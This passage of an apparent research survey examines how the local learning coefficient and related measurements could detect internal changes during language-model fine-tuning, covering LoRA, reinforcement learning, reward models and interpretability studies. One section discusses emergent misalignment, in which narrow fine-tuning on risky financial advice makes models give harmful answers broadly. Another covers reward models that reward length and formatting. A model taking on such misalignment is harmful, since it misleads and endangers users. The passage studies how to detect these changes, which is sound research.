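| None | $(a_1b_1-1)^2+(a_2b_1)^2+(a_1b_2)^2+(a_2b_2)^2$ | 3/2 |
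| Signal 2 to output 1 | $(a_1b_1-1)^2+(a_1b_2)^2+(a_2b_2)^2$ | 1 |
| Signal 2 to output 1 and signal 1 to output 2 | $(a_1b_1-1)^2+(a_2b_2)^2$ | 1 (multiplicity 2) |

Every row has the same rank and number of trained weights, but the update's LLC changes with the frozen network. In a real model, two layers with identical adapters can have different LLCs for the same reason.

Ferry and colleagues also prove that only the undetectable directions affect the exact LLC. The strength of a detectable direction's effect makes no difference, just as $u^2$ and $100u^2$ have the same LLC.

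One experiment tested how much the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the layer by adapting a small network from upright to rotated handwritten digits. Three of the network's layers had the same shape and the same LoRA rank. If every update were detectable from the data, and the correct update used the full rank, each of these layers would have an LLC of 160. The estimates were far lower, and they fell from the earlier layers to the later ones. The last layer also had the largest number of undetectable update directions.

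RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, was adapted one matrix at a time to judge how similar two sentences are. The same calculation gives an LLC of 6,112 for each matrix, but all the estimates were below 256. Much of this gap comes from the dataset's size, because each of its 512 sentence pairs has a single score and can constrain at most one direction to second order. An LLC curve for a small fine-tuning set could therefore reflect a shortage of data as much as the structure of the model.

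The linear approximation limits how well this theory can describe reorganization. In the digit experiment, the approximation's error was small early in fine-tuning but grew until it was about as large as the change in the output. The RoBERTa experiment doesn't test the approximation, because Ferry and colleagues used the linear version of the model throughout. In a linear model, the effects of changing two layers add up. A circuit in which one newly changed head reads the output of another depends on the product of the two changes, which the approximation leaves out. The theory also covers only one adapted layer, whereas LoRA runs often adapt many.

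Researchers also have to decide which weights to sample. An LLC estimate for $A$ and $B$ describes the adapter, so researchers can't compare it with the pretraining LLC of the full matrix. To follow a head from pretraining into fine-tuning, they could add $BA$ to the frozen matrix at each checkpoint and estimate the head's LLC as before.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of providing correct ones to learn from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the LLC to reinforcement learning. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The regret $G(w)$ is the best average reward that any weights can achieve minus the average reward of the current policy. The regret replaces the loss, and the posterior becomes proportional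 to $\varphi(w)e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from $n$ attempts at the task.

Earlier versions of the agent may have made some of those attempts, so the estimate weights each attempt by how much more or less likely the current policy is to act the same way. The free energy formula then holds with regret in place of loss if no attempt can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. That condition is met, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

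The theory fits reinforcement learning better than it fits repeated passes through a fixed dataset, because the agent generates new attempts at every step, so the number of samples keeps growing. But the link between this posterior and actual training is still a conjecture.

The experiment used a mouse looking for cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner and ate the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply between phases, and the LLC estimate rose. Over 25 runs, the average estimates in the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

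The theory predicted that the LLC would rise, which makes this better evidence than a match found afterwards. But the regret also showed both transitions, and the experiment didn't examine the network's components. The agents started from random weights, and the reported averages come from the settings most likely to produce two transitions.

In the second half of the last phase, the LLC estimate drifted down in every run while the policy barely changed. The network may have been finding a simpler way to represent the same behaviour. It's unclear whether this involved a reorganization, but a detector that responded to every fall in the estimate would have flagged it.

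The grid also shows when researchers can change the reference distribution. Any mixture that includes both kinds of episode has the same optimal policies, so researchers can compare agents trained on different mixtures by measuring them all on the same mixture. But if the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that walks to the corner regardless is also optimal. Once the cheese can appear elsewhere, that policy is no longer a minimum and becomes a poor starting point. New data can have the same effect on a pretrained language model.

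### What different changes should look like

The theory and the pretraining results suggest how fine-tuning should affect the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures) and the number of constrained directions. The following predictions are inferences, and they assume that researchers keep the data fixed and replace the labels with the model's own outputs.

| Change | Fisher trace | Count for the whole model | Count for each head |
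|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a circuit | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Building a new circuit | Rises | Rises | Rises in the new components |
| Moving a function to another head | May cancel out | May cancel out | Falls in the old head, rises in the new one |

Strengthening a circuit makes the loss curve more steeply in directions that the data already constrain, so it should not change the count of those directions. The LoRA result supports this prediction, since stronger effects leave the exact LLC unchanged. The same reasoning is the proposed explanation for the weak link between the count and the effect of ablation inside Pythia-1B's bracket circuit. The prediction only holds while the circuit stays active. If fine-tuning weakens a head until it contributes nothing, many of its weights can vary without changing the loss, and its count falls.

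A new circuit should raise the count because weights that used to have no effect on the output now affect it. Whether this increase is detectable depends on the data used for the estimate. The new copying circuit in the earlier example could add at most 0.15 to an estimate on all the fine-tuning data. The limit would be $30\times0.5=15$ on the copied names alone, where the circuit lowered the loss by 0.5 nats.

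A move between heads could leave the coefficient unchanged. Suppose head Q contributes $q_1q_2$ to the output, head R contributes $r_1r_2$, and the loss is $(q_1q_2+r_1r_2-1)^2$. Fine-tuning gradually moves the whole contribution from Q to R, keeping the two weights in each head equal. Each constrained direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

| | Count: Q | Count: R | Count: both | Trace: Q | Trace: R | Trace: both |
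|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q does everything | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R does everything | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The loss stays at zero and the joint values never change, so only the separate values show the move. In a real model the cancellation would be less exact, because R might need more or fewer weights than Q to do the same job.

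The exact LLC of each head would not reveal even this. When R contributes nothing, the loss in its own weights is $(r_1r_2)^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2 even though it has no curvature at zero. For larger heads, the exact LLC can distinguish a head in use from an unused one. A head with two reading and two writing weights, like the adapter above, has an exact LLC of 1 when all its weights are zero, and 3/2 when it is in use and the data constrain every entry of the product of its reading and writing weights.

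Fine-tuning can also leave a circuit intact but stop the model from using it, as when the model with copying heads P and Q learned to decline requests to repeat a name. Damage to P or Q would no longer change its answers to those requests, so both heads' counts should fall on the fine-tuning data. The counts should stay the same on ordinary text with repeated names, where the model still copies, but they would fall there too if fine-tuning had dismantled the circuit.

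## What has been measured during fine-tuning?

Eleven searches of preprints and the wider web on 4 December 2026 found no published curve of the LLC, refined LLCs or susceptibilities over a language model's fine-tuning run, whether the fine-tuning used worked examples, human preferences or rewards. The searches were partial, so such a curve may exist. The nearest measurements come from a small game-playing agent, at checkpoints throughout its training, and from a nine-billion-parameter reward model, at a single trained checkpoint. Researchers have followed language models through fine-tuning with other methods, and some used interventions to find where the change took place.

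A curve of the local learning coefficient during fine-tuning may be available soon. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* names reinforcement learning of language models as a direction for future work. Timaeus has since uploaded versions of Pythia-1B trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to Hugging Face, but the uploads don't include measurements of the coefficient.

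### A network that kept changing after its behaviour settled

In the gridworld experiment described earlier, the LLC kept falling after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, even though its policy barely changed. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for a reorganization behind this fall. They split the network into six parts and calculated each part's susceptibility to each starting position, which is positive if starting more episodes from that position would raise the part's LLC.

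When the mouse first mastered the task, the starting positions separated into two clusters. One typically contained positions where the mouse was to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, which were the most common in training because the cheese was often in the top left corner. The team interpreted this as the network handling the two groups with partly different computations. Over the rest of training, the clusters merged as the LLC fell, which suggested that the network was simplifying two computations into one.

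They tested this by steering the network's activations. They recorded the activations for a position, then again with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse, and added part of the difference to the first set. They measured how much they had to add before the mouse stopped heading for the cheese. If the clusters reflect different computations, one group of positions should need a larger addition than the other.

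The clusters passed this test. In 79 runs with the cheese placed at random, the directions that stood out in the susceptibilities resisted steering more on average in three of the five layers tested. At the layer used to define the clusters, this held in 76% of runs.

If the network had been merging two computations, the difference in resistance to steering should have shrunk, but in a set of 104 runs it grew. Among the 79 runs that had gone through the corner-seeking phase, the average difference rose from 0.11 at the start of the final phase to 0.18 at the end of training. Among the 25 that had skipped that phase, it rose from 0.19 to 0.30. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge the tension between this result and the geometry, which suggests a merger. Resistance to steering may not be the right test of whether two computations have merged.

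The experiment does count in favour of the LLC over simple curvature. During the final phase, the LLC estimate fell almost without interruption. Its rank correlation with the training step averaged −0.99 over ten runs, compared with only −0.49 for the trace of the Hessian. However, a steady fall has no turning points, so the method that divides training into stages would identify no stage boundaries there.

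Susceptibilities also picked out data that mattered later. In the first phase, when the mouse moved up or left at random, a few unusual starting positions had much larger susceptibilities than others like them. In these, the cheese was next to the top left corner and the mouse was along a nearby wall. The team trained new agents without those positions:

| Training positions | Runs | In the final phase by checkpoint 5,000 | In the final phase by the end |
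|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the unusual positions | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Without their mirror images | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |

A measurement from early in training therefore identified data that helped cause a later transition. This is closer to prediction than anything in the language-model experiments, although the susceptibilities didn't predict when the transition would happen.

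At the end of training, agents that had gone through the corner-seeking phase had more distinct clusters than agents that had skipped it. They had also reached the final phase later, so their clusters had had less time to merge. When the team compared all the agents 6,000 steps after each entered the final phase, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two fine-tuned models compared at the same step could likewise differ because one reached its current phase later, even if their earlier training had no lasting effect.

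### A reward model with nine billion parameters

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better. Reward models often learn to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted responses, because the response marked as better in the training data is more often the longer one.

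Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used susceptibilities to reduce a reward model's bias toward longer or more formatted responses. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B Instruct into a reward model with one pass through a public dataset of about 75,000 pairs. Then they sampled weights near the trained checkpoint and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The longer or more formatted response is correct in RM-Bench's Easy split and wrong in its Hard split.

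The team used these covariances to calculate how much weight to give each training pair so that the loss would rise on Easy and fall on Hard. They then trained new reward models on the reweighted pairs, swapping the labels of the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, including chat, code and mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

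| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target per split | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Targets for each kind of prompt | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, so it became less biased without becoming more accurate overall. Accuracy on Hard rose by 36.0 points for chat prompts but only 0.3 for code. The team took both the targets and the scores from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

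The susceptibilities still seem to have provided information beyond length, because weights based on length alone did much worse. Those weights overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more than the susceptibility-based weights did.

The weights also helped explain a side effect. After the first version of the reweighting, the reward models' accuracy on the Easy split fell by 44.1 points for questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by only 13.3 points.

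None of this shows what happened inside the model. The susceptibilities measured how benchmark losses responded, with no breakdown by attention head or layer, and the team didn't look for a circuit. The retrained models may have learned a different way to judge responses, which would be a reorganization, or they may judge them in the same way with less weight on length, which would be a reweighting.

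The weights from the 9B model also raised accuracy on Hard in other models, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of what the susceptibilities measured must therefore be common to the Gemma models. This is useful for improving data but less encouraging for a detector, which has to pick up differences between two checkpoints of one model. Those differences are likely to be much smaller than the differences between models.

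### Sampling at this scale

The reward-model experiment shows that sampling can give useful results in a fine-tuned model of this size. The team used RMSPropSGLD, the sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, with $n\beta=300$ and a very strong penalty, $\gamma=50{,}000$. Once the noise and the penalty balance, each weight is typically no more than about $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}=0.0045$ from its checkpoint value. In Ji and colleagues' test of the standard sampler on Pythia-1B, noise moved each weight by about 0.04. The reward-model draws probably described that model's neighbourhood much better, though the distance alone doesn't show how much its predictions changed.

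The patterning formula assumes small changes in the losses, but the changes it predicted were about as large as the losses themselves. The team therefore used it only for the direction of the change and tuned the strength by trial and error.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. An LLC estimate should take far less, because most of that time probably went to calculating the loss on all 74,508 training pairs at each draw. Between draws, the sampler processed only 480 pairs, in 30 steps with batches of 16. If a sampling step takes three times as much compute per pair as a loss calculation, sampling accounts for about 2% of the total, or 40 GPU-hours. This rough estimate suggests that a well-funded research group could afford an LLC curve for a model of this size.

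### When does emergent misalignment begin?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It would be a good test for a detector because the wider change is easy to miss if nobody asks the model the right questions.

In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly tracking the logarithm of the loss. One of the models was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on risky financial advice. If the same relationship holds within a single training run, misalignment need not have a separate onset, and most of the information about its timing is already in the loss curve.

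A logarithmic relationship between loss and misalignment can still look like a late, sudden onset. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 nats early in training and from 0.10 to 0.05 later. Each fall halves the loss and so adds the same amount of misalignment, but the second is barely visible on the loss curve. Small evaluation samples can also produce an apparent jump. In the same experiments, the largest difference in alignment scores between runs with different learning schedules shrank as the evaluation sample grew, which suggests that much of it was noise.

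The varied schedules were an attempt to reach other solutions, perhaps ones that give bad financial advice without the wider misalignment. None of the runs produced such a solution. They may all have ended at the same minimum, or at different minima with the same problem. LLC estimates might help distinguish these cases, but not easily, because the learning rate itself can shift the LLC.

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable under perturbation than the narrow one. This is the closest that work on emergent misalignment comes to measuring the LLC. Their result would fit with the broad solution having a lower LLC, which might help to explain why training tends to find it. But stability under a particular perturbation can also come from lower curvature, which doesn't change the exact LLC. The study also compares two solutions, so it doesn't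 show when the model moved to either one during fine-tuning.

### A pretrained circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

Interventions show more clearly what fine-tuning changes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* studies how cues in a prompt bias a model towards one answer to a multiple-choice question. The models went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses, and then a final stage of reinforcement learning. The cues' effect grew during reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Certain attention heads also came to attend more to the cued answer during this stage.

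The experiment tested whether attention was responsible by swapping attention in six middle layers between the models from the two stages. If cues changed 20% of answers before the final stage and 30% after it, a swap that accounted for 60% of the difference would move the figure by six percentage points. On kinds of cue held back from the main analysis, the swap accounted for 48–78% of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference.

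The difference is less precisely localized than the six-layer result might suggest. In the Tulu models, random sets of layers accounted for 63–74% of the difference when they included layer 17. That layer contains the main head that writes the cue's effect into the residual stream, so much of the change may pass through it.

Fine-tuning strengthened the circuit, which was already present after pretraining, so this is a reweighting. Interventions have established this reweighting in real language models, so it could serve as a control for a detector of reorganization. However, the experiment compares only the final models from each stage, so it doesn't show when during reinforcement learning the cues became more influential.

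### What supervised and reinforcement learning add

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses, seems to add more new structure than reinforcement learning does. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes circuit analyses from 2025 in which many new attention heads became active during SFT and far fewer during GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Under GRPO, heads became active and were then kept or adjusted over repeated rounds. Prakash and colleagues had also found added heads after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

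*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar contrast with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The crosscoder gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 0 means that only the original model uses the feature and a score near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model does. After SFT, many features scored above 0.8 and a smaller but noticeable number scored near 0. After reinforcement learning, most features remained shared. The contrast appeared in two Qwen models, with more extreme scores in the larger one.

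A new feature may not reflect a new mechanism. If fine-tuning rotates a model's representation of a concept, a crosscoder could list the old and new versions as separate features even though the same heads read and write them. Barez and colleagues' warning about drifting representations applies here. The head counts are more direct evidence of reorganization, but they depend on the cutoff for counting a head as part of a circuit.

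If the contrast is real, SFT should raise the number of constrained directions in more components than reinforcement learning does. Comparing per-head LLC estimates would be a simple first test, and it needs only the models from before and after fine-tuning.

### Changes in the geometry of activations

Several teams have measured the geometry of a model's activations instead of that of its loss. This usually takes less compute, because collecting activations requires only a forward pass. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* mainly examines how many directions the activations spread across. During pretraining, this number first collapses, then grows by a factor of two to three, and then some directions come to dominate again. The paper calls the second and third phases entropy-seeking and compression-seeking.

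The pattern continues during fine-tuning, where SFT often spreads the activations across more directions and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers tends to concentrate them. The phases are also relevant to choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune, since the checkpoints that adapted best to SFT came at about the end of the first compression-seeking phase, well before the peak in factual question answering. Munn and Wei used the LLC for a similar purpose, and it would be useful to know whether the two methods lead to the same choice.

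*Less is More* (2025) measures the number of directions in which an activation vector differs from its near neighbours. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on a dataset, this number fell for held-out text from that dataset but not for text from other sources, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The measurement therefore depends on the reference data, as the LLC does, and testing only on general text would have missed the change.

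*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) examines a model's weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which separates the directions in which a matrix stretches its input from the amount of stretching in each direction. During SFT, accuracy on problems unlike the training data peaked early and then fell, even though accuracy on familiar problems kept improving. Reinforcement learning later recovered much of the lost accuracy. The amounts of stretching hardly changed during either stage, but the directions rotated, and the loss and recovery of accuracy tracked those rotations.

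The early peak is a turning point that the training loss would not show. But it can be measured directly by testing on unfamiliar problems, so the rotations matter mainly as a possible explanation. Rotations alone also don't show whether a mechanism moved, since a head can write to a rotated direction while later components adjust to read from it.

### A transition that the loss does not show

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* makes the boldest claim about timing. It tracks a quantity that turns positive when the signal for the correct next token outweighs competition from near-synonyms. In LoRA runs on five kinds of model, this quantity stayed negative for four passes through the data and then crossed zero. The effective number of candidate tokens fell from 9.9 to 1.1, and over several passes the correct token rose from 100th place to first. The loss fell smoothly throughout,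 and the paper claims that it does not reveal the most important event in fine-tuning.

We would expect the loss to change smoothly if the event is a change of ranking. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one's score relative to the other rises steadily from −1 to +1. Its probability then rises smoothly from 27% to 73%.

| Relative score | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Rank |
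|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 2nd |
| −0.1 | 48% | 0.74 | 2nd |
| +0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | 1st |
| +1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1st |

The rank jumps between the two middle rows, although hardly anything has changed. The other measures in the full analysis could respond to deeper changes, but they still describe competition between tokens. Even an accurate date for this transition would not show whether any component had changed its role, because the model might simply have become more confident.

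### Patching at closely spaced checkpoints

*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) comes closest to using interventions to find when changes occur. It fine-tunes three speech language models at three learning rates each and examines ten early checkpoints from every run. At each checkpoint, it patches between the pretrained and fine-tuned models in both directions at several layer boundaries. The character error rate on a test set of dialect speech indicates whether the layers before or after the boundary are responsible for a change in performance.

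The selected checkpoint is the one with the highest error rate between the second and the ninth. In all nine runs, it fell between the third and the eighth, so errors rose and then dropped within this short window. In all three models, the peak came latest at the highest learning rate. The checkpoint was selected before the patching curves were inspected, so it could not be chosen to suit the result.

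Patching whole layers can't distinguish one attention head from another, and an error rate that rises and falls doesn't by itself imply a reorganization. But the design could provide a series of interventions close enough together to compare with a turning point, which the LLC experiments in fine-tuning lack.

### Cost, timing and location

The methods differ in what they need at each checkpoint and in how precisely they can locate a change.

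| Measurement | Work at each checkpoint | When researchers applied it | What it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities (Elliott and colleagues) | Thousands of sampling steps | Throughout an agent's training from scratch | Parts of the network and starting positions |
| Susceptibilities (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | Thousands of sampling steps, and the loss on every training pair at each draw | After fine-tuning | Training pairs |
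| Attention swaps (*Many Biases, One Circuit*) | Test runs with attention from another model | Between stages of fine-tuning | Layers |
| Layer patching (*Collapse, Repair, and Drift*) | A test run for each boundary and direction | At ten early checkpoints | Layers |
| Crosscoder (*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*) | Training a new network | After fine-tuning | Features |
| Spread of activations (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*) | Forward passes | During pretraining and fine-tuning | The model as a whole |
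| Singular vectors (*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*) | A calculation on the weights, with no data | During SFT and reinforcement learning | Weight matrices |

Fine-tuning runs can be very short, so the difference in compute matters more than it did in pretraining. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracks the shape of the cloud of activations, including its clusters and loops, while four models with about one to seven billion parameters are trained on preferred chatbot responses. The smaller models train for 300 steps, with 32 examples per step. To catch the earliest changes, the study saves a checkpoint every five steps for the first 50 steps, instead of every 50 or 100.

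Sampling on that schedule would take a lot of compute. If each of the four chains in the reward-model experiment made 100 draws, the sampler processed 192,000 pairs. That is about two and a half times the reward model's training data, and 20 times the 9,600 examples in one of these 300-step runs. Sampling at ten early checkpoints would therefore take 200 times as many examples as the run. Researchers could use shorter chains, but these might underestimate the contribution of weakly constrained weights. They could also space the checkpoints further apart, but then a change as brief as the speech models' early rise in errors could fall between two of them.
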